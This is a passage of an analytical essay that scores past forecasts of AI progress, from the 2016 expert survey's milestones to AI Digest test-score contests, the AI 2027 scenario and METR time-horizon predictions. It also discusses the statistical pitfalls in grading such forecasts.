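The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 264 repeat participants, has the same limitation. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists gave probabilities for how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They used statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10.

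| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The deadline stayed at 2040, so the passage of time alone should have lowered the expected levels slightly. In 2026 the experts gave a 35 per cent chance of level 9 or above. If the yearly chance of reaching that level is constant, losing nine months lowers a probability of that size by only about 1.5 percentage points. The expected levels rose instead, so new information or reconsideration must have slightly more than offset the lost time.

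Individual answers changed much more than the averages suggest. After the same nine months of public news, 15 per cent of participants raised their expected level of AI impact by more than one point, 11 per cent lowered it by more than one point, and the rest stayed within a point of their earlier forecast.

The superforecasters also closed about half of their gap with the experts, from 0.36 to 0.17. If superforecasters repeatedly moved towards the experts' earlier view, they could predict their own revisions and ought to make them sooner. Two waves are too few to show whether they do this repeatedly. A reviewer could test for it using LEAP's later waves, because panellists give a probability for every level, so the reviewer can calculate the variance as well as the mean. The panel's question about the date of AGI has no earlier answers to compare.

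### Consistent forecasters who disagree

A forecaster can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose one person thinks the yearly risk of AGI is 1 per cent and another thinks it is 10 per cent. Their median dates are 69 and 6.6 years away. If neither sees a reason to change their estimate of the risk, both median dates move back a year for each year without AGI, and both sets of forecasts satisfy the martingale property. Only outcomes can show whose forecasts are more accurate. After ten years without AGI, the first person will have a log score of −0.10 and the second −1.05.

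Other people moving towards a forecaster's position is an unreliable sign of that forecaster's accuracy. Lewis gives the example of ten questions on which the consensus is 90 per cent and correctly calibrated. Someone who says 99 per cent on all of them will see the consensus move their way nine times out of ten, as those events happen. But their average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the consensus score of 0.090, because of the one event that doesn't happen.

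People who expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027 all along can likewise point out that the AI Futures Project now agrees with them. That makes their forecast look more plausible, but it does not show that they forecast better than people who lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. Who forecast better depends on when the capability arrives and how much probability each person gave that date along the way.

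## Scoring the 2016 expert survey by its milestones

The median respondent to the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2056. To judge how far to trust that date, we can check the same group's forecasts of nearer milestones, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry.

This method assumes that people who are accurate about the next ten years are also accurate about the next 40. That would be true if one habit, such as expecting all progress too soon, affected both kinds of forecast, but it could be false if the nearer tasks only needed more of the research already under way in 2016, while HLMI needed discoveries that nobody could foresee. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the survey's paper, expected the milestones to provide evidence about the reliability of individual experts. But each respondent saw only four milestones, so they are a better test of the group than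 of any one person.

### Thirty-two tasks and two wordings

The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 21 per cent of the 1,634 researchers invited took part. The invitation did not mention the topic, which should have made the survey less likely to attract people with strong views about AI's future. Respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of the people who did not reply.

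AI Impacts asked each respondent when four tasks, chosen at random from 32 narrow tasks, would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year, whether or not any of them wanted to. As with HLMI, half of the respondents named dates and the other half gave probabilities, in this case for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Some tasks had as few as 24 respondents across both wordings, so a median for one wording can be based on about a dozen answers.

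The wording of the questions strongly affected what the group seemed to expect by 2026. When respondents named dates, the median date for a 50 per cent chance fell within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks. When they gave probabilities for the same period, the median was at least 50 per cent for only 16 tasks. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer and got 20 tasks.

### Levermore's score

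*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, March 2023) was the first full scoring of the survey. Levermore used only the answers that named dates, because the other version of the question asked about fixed periods, the shortest of which had not yet ended. About 6.5 years had passed since the survey, but Levermore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years with what laboratories had publicly achieved by February 2023, because a feasible task might take up to a year to implement.

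Levermore judged that AI had met 10 milestones and missed 22, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 15 met. The ten were:

- sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes
- showing a filmed scene from a new angle
- transcribing speech
- learning to sort very long lists
- writing simple Python programs
- answering factual questions, in three separate tasks
- explaining a computer's moves in a game
- playing poker well enough to win the World Series

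Levermore estimated a probability for each task by eye, and these added up to about nine milestones, close to the ten that AI had met.

For the Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last date that had passed. If the 10 per cent date had gone by but the 50 per cent date had not, the forecast counted as 10 per cent. Tasks that had not reached their 10 per cent date also counted as 10 per cent. That left 24 tasks at 10 per cent, seven at 50 and one at 90. Six of the 24 had happened, at a cost of 0.81 each, so the average was

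(6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.2125

The first version of the article gave 0.19. Levermore (2023) corrected this to 0.21 in a later version, which agrees with the published rulings.

Levermore also tested whether the respondents would have scored better if they had expected every milestone later or sooner. The last column of the table gives these scores, recalculated from the published rulings and the rounding rule above.

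| Change to every date | First version | Corrected version | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The published figures are not fully consistent. For dates 1.5 times later, both versions give 0.26 in the summary but 0.27 in the main text. For dates 1.5 times sooner, the first version gives 0.27 in the summary but 0.26 in the main text. The published scores for later dates match the rulings only if a task is given a 0 per cent chance, instead of 10 per cent, before its 10 per cent date. The corrected scores for sooner dates don't match the rulings under either rule.

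The original dates still score best in the recalculation, but by a smaller margin. Moving them all by a factor of 1.5 worsens the score by 0.03 or 0.04, compared with 0.06 or 0.08 in the corrected version. This weakens one of Levermore's conclusions, that readers should put slightly less trust in estimates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than the experts'. For HLMI, that would mean dates before about 2043 or after 2076.

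### Whether 0.21 is a good score

Levermore warned that rounding down was unfair to the respondents, and for some tasks it was. For writing good Python code, their 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates were 3, 10 and 20 years away. Rounding down gives a 10 per cent chance at 5.5 years. A straight line between the first two points gives

10 + 40 × (5.5 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 24 per cent

AI had met this milestone, so the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.57.

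But interpolation also raises the forecasts for tasks that AI had not managed. The probability of AI beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which increases the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64. Over all 32 tasks the gains and losses almost cancel out, so the average score is 0.22 instead of 0.21.

Both figures are better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would score by always saying 50 per cent. A more demanding benchmark is a forecaster who knew roughly how many tasks AI would manage but not which ones. The interpolated forecasts add up to 9.2 tasks, or 29 per cent of the 32, and giving every task a 29 per cent chance would also have scored 0.22. Against this benchmark the respondents' skill score is about zero, so their views on which tasks were easier did not improve their score, and their good result reflects a sound estimate of the overall pace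 of progress.

Levermore was more positive about those views. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. But that was a single random draw, and it scored worse than average. With Levermore's rounding, the average over all possible reassignments is 0.27, and about 11 per cent of them score at least as well as the real forecasts. This is weak evidence that the respondents could tell which tasks would come first.

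### Luck and round numbers

Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts in Asterisk a few months later and at first found them astonishingly good. He agreed with Levermore's ten milestones and added an eleventh, writing a high-school history essay, which he dated to 2023, the year of the median forecast. By his count, the respondents' dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. But his table shows that they were too early for at least seven, because two tasks had arrived a year late and five were overdue.

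Alexander also noted that only one task, Angry Birds, had missed its 90 per cent date, but that date had passed for only three tasks.

Alexander became more doubtful when he looked at AI Impacts' repeat of the survey in 2022. The new respondents' forecasts were too late for all nine milestones he could grade, including some that AI had already met. He suspects that many researchers choose a number of years to express how hard a task sounds, and would give the same number whenever someone asked. The 2016 answers fit this suspicion, since 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away.

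If he is right, forecasters could look more or less skilled depending on when they were surveyed. Suppose researchers always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, and AI manages it in 2023. Those who answered in 2016 will be off by one year, while those who answered in 2022 will be off by five, despite having six more years of information.

### Rulings at the ten-year mark

The survey's tenth anniversary passed in mid-2026, so we can now score both wordings. The rulings in this table are our own and follow Levermore's reading of "feasible", under which a task was feasible in mid-2026 if a laboratory completes it by mid-2027.

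| Ruling | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Met by early 2023 (10) | Levermore's ten |
| Met since then (3) | history essay; Putnam mathematics competition; 5 km race |
| Disputed (3) | proving new theorems; playing a random computer game; beating professional testers at all Atari games |
| Open (16) | folding laundry; assembling Lego; phone banking; translating as well as an amateur; translating a newly discovered language; learning a language from subtitled films; reading aloud like an actor; recognising an object from one picture; a Top 40 song; a convincing Taylor Swift song; a best-selling novel; Angry Birds; StarCraft 2; Go with limited practice; Atari after 20 minutes' practice; working out the physics of a virtual world |

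**The Putnam competition.** Respondents predicted when AI would do as well as the best entrants in this contest for North American undergraduates. In December 2025 the company Axiom gave that day's problems to its system AxiomProver, which solved all 12 with computer-checked proofs, as Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes. It finished eight of them within the exam time. Each problem is worth 10 points, so those eight would have earned 80. The best student scored 110 out of 120, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). We count the milestone as met because the question set no time limit and a laboratory would have had until mid-2027 to make such a system faster.

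The **5 km race** milestone required a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners through city streets. In April 2026 a humanoid robot that steered itself ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Its average pace was equivalent to 11:57 for 5 km, faster than the men's road record of 12:49. The robot did not race the best humans over 5 km, but the milestone can be feasible without such a race.

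**Proving new theorems.** AI had to prove theorems good enough for top journals, routinely and on its own, "including generating the theorems to prove". The proving is no longer in doubt:

- In May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) covered the first journal papers to include AxiomProver's proofs.
- In June, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test described by Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.
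- In October, OpenAI released 372 results that an internal model had found when given about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, rate at least three of them as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

OpenAI's model also worked largely on its own. Almost all the results came from one AI agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). People chose the problems, so the dispute is about generating the theorems. In 27 per cent of cases the model solved only special cases, and it arguably had to work out for itself which weaker theorem it could prove.

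**Playing a random game.** AI had to play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes' practice. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, puts AI systems into interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it with a special test setup. The test requires the same kind of quick learning, but it uses purpose-built puzzles, whereas the survey's question included difficult commercial games.

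Levermore and Alexander both ruled that AI had not beaten professional game testers at all Atari games. But *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a paper on a system called Agent57, titled "Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark". That benchmark covers 57 games, so the ruling depends on whether "all Atari games" means the standard set or every game made for the console.

The only rulings we have on the 16 open tasks are "not met" verdicts from 2023, which are too old to rely on. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024), offers one hint about songs. The researchers surveyed gave at least an even chance that AI would produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's by 2028, so they did not regard the task as finished. We also cannot make a final ruling of "not feasible in mid-2026" until mid-2027, but we can rule a task "met" at any time.

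### The score after ten years

The table gives the Brier scores for both wordings. For the answers that named dates, the probability follows a straight line between the stated points and stays at 90 per cent after the last one. Each range covers every way of settling the three disputed tasks, and the ranges in the last row also cover every way of settling the 16 open ones.

| | Respondents who named dates | Respondents who gave probabilities |
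|---|---|---|
| Tasks expected by mid-2026 | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| Score on the 16 met or disputed tasks | 0.21–0.26 | 0.30–0.39 |
| Score on all 32, if no open task was feasible | 0.31–0.33 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Score on all 32, if every open task was feasible | 0.22–0.24 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Widest possible range on all 32 | 0.17–0.38 | 0.21–0.45 |

The score on the 16 met or disputed tasks is a poor guide. News reports cover AI's successes far more often than its continuing failures, so the tasks with recent evidence are mostly ones that AI has managed. Scoring only those tasks favours whichever group expected more progress.

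Across all 32 tasks, how accurate the forecasts look depends on how the question was worded. Respondents who gave probabilities expected about 13 successes. AI has already succeeded at 13, so each further success would make those respondents look more pessimistic. Respondents who named dates expected about 18 successes, and they would be right about the overall pace if five or six of the 19 disputed and open tasks were feasible by mid-2026. A reviewer could therefore report that the 2016 experts were too cautious or too optimistic about the same ten years, depending on which half of the respondents the reviewer scored.

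Eight of the 19 unsettled tasks, including both song tasks, don't affect the score of the respondents who named dates. These respondents gave each of the eight a 50 per cent chance by 2026, so each scores 0.25 whether or not it was feasible by then. Phone banking, laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds and Atari after 20 minutes' practice affect the score most. The same respondents gave each of these a 90 per cent chance by 2026, so each one that was still infeasible makes the average score 0.025 higher than if it had been feasible.

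### What came early and what came late

Levermore concluded in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The next table compares the median 50 per cent date for each milestone with the year it arrived. The arrival years up to 2023 come from Alexander.

| Area | Two or more years early | Within about a year | Overdue in 2023 |
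|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Putnam (expected 2051, met 2025) | – | – |
| Language and code | Python (2026, met 2021); open-ended questions (2026, met 2022); questions with no settled answer (2026, met 2022) | history essay (2023, met 2023); simple factual questions (2021, met 2022); sorting lists (2021, met 2022) | – |
| Images and sound | new view of a scene (2026, met 2021); transcription (2026, met 2022) | classing unfamiliar objects (2020, met 2021) | – |
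| Games | explaining moves (2026, met 2022) | poker (2019, met 2019) | Angry Birds (2020); StarCraft (2021); Atari after 20 minutes (2021) |
| Robots and services | – | 5 km race (2026, met 2026) | laundry (2021); phone banking (2022) |

The largest errors by far are in mathematics. AI solved a full Putnam paper about 25 years before the survey's median date. If OpenAI's results meet the theorem-proving milestone, that milestone came 40 years early. The running robot arrived on schedule, so robotics no longer looks uniformly slow.

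Some of the overdue tasks may reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. The question was about what a leading laboratory *could* do within a year, and few companies have much reason to master Angry Birds. Levermore pointed out that a task may be feasible even if no one has done it, so counting public achievements underestimates what AI could do. Levermore recommended that future surveys ask what AI will have done, because judges can check that.

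### Why 32 tasks are not 32 tests

A single advance can meet several milestones at once. Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT with meeting five of them when it came out in late 2022. Those five, half of Levermore's total, reflect one event more than five separate forecasting successes.

If OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months later and nobody else had built anything similar, Levermore would have counted five milestones instead of ten. About nine were expected, so the respondents would have looked too optimistic. Yet their Brier score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.14, because Levermore's rounding had put three of the five missing tasks at only 10 per cent.

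Statisticians can express the loss of evidence as an effective sample size. If the errors on any two of n tasks have a correlation of ρ, the average error is only as informative as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.4. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even a modest one would leave the survey with little power to distinguish good judgement from luck.

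### From narrow tasks to HLMI

HLMI covers *every* task, so its arrival depends on the slowest one. A group could forecast the average task correctly and still be wrong about HLMI by decades if it misjudged the last few tasks. The overdue tasks in the survey may therefore be more relevant to HLMI than the early successes, although they too are much narrower than most jobs.

The respondents also don't seem to have based their HLMI dates on their views about tasks. Any machine that does everything better than people could also prove publishable theorems, so HLMI cannot come before theorem proving. But among the respondents who named dates, the median was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for theorem proving. Different people answered the two questions, and the averaged curves in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* have the right order, with theorem proving at 43 years and HLMI at 45. Even so, if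 people answer the two kinds of question in different ways, accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-range forecasters are also good long-range ones. But Levermore cites research suggesting that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, which makes it plausible that skill also carries over from near events to distant ones.

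When respondents to the 2016 survey named dates, the median was more than ten years away for only four tasks: the Putnam competition, proving theorems, writing a best-selling novel, and translating a newly discovered language. As of 2023, their forecasts for the nearer tasks had been about right on average. AI has completed one of the four distant tasks decades early, and arguably a second.

This suggests that the respondents' accuracy did not extend to longer horizons, but a distant forecast can be proved wrong within ten years only if the task is achieved early. The respondents gave each of the four tasks a chance of 10 per cent or slightly less by 2026. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one by then was 32 per cent, so the Putnam result alone is not very surprising. The chance of at least two was only about 4 per cent, but the true figure must be higher because the two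 mathematical tasks are closely related and were likely to be achieved together. If AI wrote a best-seller or deciphered a language early, that would be stronger evidence that the group's long-range dates were too late, because neither task depends as directly on progress in mathematics.

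## Scoring tournaments and scenarios of 2022 to 2026

Judges still disagree about whether AI has achieved some of the tasks in the 2016 survey. Since that survey, many forecasters have predicted scores on named tests, company revenues or the dates of public events, which are easier to check. But these forecasts differ in issue date, horizon and wording, so each set supports only some comparisons.

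### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared 80 superforecasters with 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Both groups stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so neither had the advantage of later news.

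By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
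| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a test score, such a percentage makes sense only as the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one. It is unsuitable for a Brier score, because the judge sets the threshold after seeing the result. Over many questions, an ideal forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, giving an average "Brier score" of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. A forecaster who said AI was certain to reach every possible test score would get a perfect Brier score of 0.

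All eight percentages are below 50, so both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four results are not independent, because they partly reflect the same advances, as do several of the 2016 survey's milestones.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their lead on the AI questions may be partly due to a general optimism about technology in their own field.

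The typical individual in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI results in the table, but it did well overall because many other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. It had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. A sharper test is due in 2030, when the institute will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The superforecasters will lead by 0.08 in log score if he doesn't, and the experts will lead by 2.2 if he does.

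### Metaculus against chance

Metaculus compared its users' AI forecasts with chance, not with another group's forecasts. Its review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about numbers or dates. It scored the number and date questions using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), with each question's range scaled from 0 to 1, so the scores are not in years.

| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numbers and dates |
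|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus' weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The community's skill score against chance is 0.17 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on the questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus concluded that its users did better on numbers and dates, but the two chance baselines are not equally hard to beat. For numbers and dates, the baseline spreads the probability evenly over the range that the question's writer chose, so a needlessly wide range raises the community's skill score by making the baseline worse.

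Critics had called the yes-or-no forecasts near chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of the questions. It also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts, and this crowd scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. A score of 0.207 is therefore compatible with good calibration, but it doesn't show that the forecasts contained much information. If only 18 of the 64 questions had resolved yes, giving every question a 28 per cent chance would have scored slightly better, at 0.202.

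Metaculus averaged each question's scores from the first forecast until the question closed to new ones. This can be unfair when a question closes long before it resolves, because forecasters cannot respond to later news. Suppose two identical questions resolve yes at the end of 2024, and the crowd gives the event 60 per cent throughout 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and 90 per cent in 2024. The score is 0.16 for a question that closes at the end of 2022 and 0.087 for one that stays open for all three years.

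An early closing date matters when comparing Metaculus with a site that keeps its questions open until the event, though not when measuring how well the crowd forecasts two years ahead. A fair comparison between the sites would match forecasts by the time left before resolution. The review doesn't do this, and it pools forecasts from different dates, so its results can't show whether Metaculus users became better at forecasting AI.

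### Contests on test scores

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted AI systems' test scores for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected the best MATH score to be about 13 per cent in June 2022 and just over 50 per cent in 2025. A Google model reached about 50 per cent in June 2022, so almost four years of expected progress took ten months. Participants in the 2022 tournament could have known about this result by October, but they underestimated how high the MATH score would go.

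Forecasters in the 2025 round of the AI Digest survey did better. Epoch AI reports that there were 421 of them and that half expected HLMI by 2030. The table's second column gives two starting scores wherever OpenAI's o3 model raised the record while the survey was still open.

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
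| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The close match on RE-Bench may be partly luck, since the result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and other leading models might have done better. Participants also did not all have the same information, because the survey's starting scores were updated several weeks after it opened. Some people who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were still reasoning from a starting score of 55 per cent. Comparing two participants fairly therefore requires knowing when each one answered.

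The same people greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting point explains at most about a fifth of the $14.4 billion error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

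Participants also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60 per cent to a rise for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50 per cent. Three questions are too few to judge much about the participants' skill.

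People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Epoch AI points out that someone who expects rapid progress on tests can still have a long timeline if they doubt that the tests measure progress towards HLMI. A contest to predict test scores cannot determine whether the tests measure that progress.

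### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

The scenario AI 2027 describes one possible course of events, without a probability for each prediction. The AI Futures Project grades it by asking how fast reality has moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario has a quantity rising in a straight line, the calculation is:

pace = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the figures for SWE-bench Verified. The best score started at 72 per cent, and the scenario predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. The pace was therefore

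(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 0.19

A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario. Here the score rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount, although it ended only 10.5 percentage points below the prediction. The pace is also very sensitive to the starting score. It would have been 0.25 with a starting score of 71 per cent and 0.13 with one of 73 per cent.

In February 2026, the project put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65 per cent. It averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and it did not want that subject to dominate. The mean of all 15 would have been 75 per cent, and the median 84 per cent. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the pace was 1.04 against a typical run of the project's 2025 model and 0.66 against the curve it had originally published, which contained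 an error. The published curve is the right basis for judging what the project told readers in April 2025.

By August, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated a pace of 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. For example, if three paces are 0.19, 0.8 and 1, their average is 0.66, and dropping the first raises it to 0.9 even if progress has not sped up.

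New evidence about the starting value can distort the pace too. The scenario included estimates of uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low figure for uplift, 17 per cent, came mostly from a lower estimate of its starting value. For example, if a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal speed, but later research suggests that it rose from 1.0 to 1.25, the pace is 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 measured from the original starting point and 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 measured from the corrected one.

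The AI Futures Project says its original estimate was too high partly because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Scoring the scenario on the low pace therefore penalises it for lacking information that came out after publication. The pace is still useful for predicting what happens next, which is the project's main purpose. In the scenario, rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027.

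The verdicts on events are less exact. The project found most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 on pace and thought that the scenario's early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, had held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter did worse. It described China merging its AI projects under state direction, but the project saw no sign of this. It also described the leading American company as having stronger security than the project thinks real companies have achieved. These are the project's verdicts on its own work, though it published the figures behind the quantitative ones.

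### Why a pace is not a proper score

A pace does not reflect how confident the forecaster was. If the AI Futures Project had given SWE-bench Verified a 20 per cent chance of reaching 85 per cent by mid-2025, its Brier score on that question would be 0.04, whereas an 80 per cent chance would give 0.64. The pace is 0.19 in both cases, so a pace cannot be converted into a Brier score, and comparing the scenario's pace of 0.65 with the Metaculus community's Brier score of 0.207 would be meaningless.

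Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. One prediction with a pace of 0.5 and another with a pace of 1.5 average 1, the same as two correct predictions.

Scoring the distance from 1 would prevent this, but it would encourage forecasters to exaggerate the progress they expect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a test score is equally likely to rise by 5 or 20 points, so the expected rise is 12.5. If the judge squares the gap between the pace and 1, predicting 12.5 gives an average penalty of 0.36. Predicting 17 lowers it to 0.26, because a larger prediction shrinks the penalty if the score rises by 20.

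### Forecasting METR's time horizon

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the longest "80 per cent time horizon" that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates this figure. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve to a model's success rate across task lengths. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80 per cent.

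The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts at slightly less than two doublings a year.

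On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median. A record cannot fall, so the experts' median could be right only if the record rose by less than 10 per cent over the rest of the year. Although the survey lasted only three weeks, anyone who answered after 8 May had much better information than someone who answered in April.

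Later reports make such a small rise very unlikely. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate, so the working week cannot be compared directly with the panel's forecasts. But if the 80 per cent horizon had also doubled every 3.6 months since 8 May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year, four times the experts' median. All three groups would then have made nearly the same large error, so the question would be of little use for judging which group forecast better.

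Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI Digest contest, also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative.

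A forecast of a record can prove too low at any time before its deadline but can't prove too high until the deadline, so early verdicts on these forecasts have the opposite bias to early verdicts on arrival dates. Early verdicts can also be premature. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra describes deciding that a prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had failed, then finding the case more ambiguous.

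The measurements are uncertain as well. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at between 5.3 and 66 hours, and warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Most of Cotra's range was above that limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Even the smaller correction would raise the May record from 3.1 to about 4 hours, above all three of the panel's medians. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of the growth rate are easier to judge than forecasts of the exact horizon.

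Time-horizon forecasts from different years are also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who was wrong by a factor of three when horizons were a few minutes long may have misjudged AI's abilities far less than one who made the same error in 2026.

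### Too slow on test scores, too fast on public reaction

Whether forecasters expected too much or too little depended heavily on the kind of question.

| Subject | Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 | Forecasts from late 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | far too slow | about right on FrontierMath |
| Software and AI research | – | too fast on SWE-bench Verified; about right on RE-Bench; too slow on METR's horizon |
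| Cybersecurity and computer use | – | too slow |
| AI companies' revenue | – | too slow |
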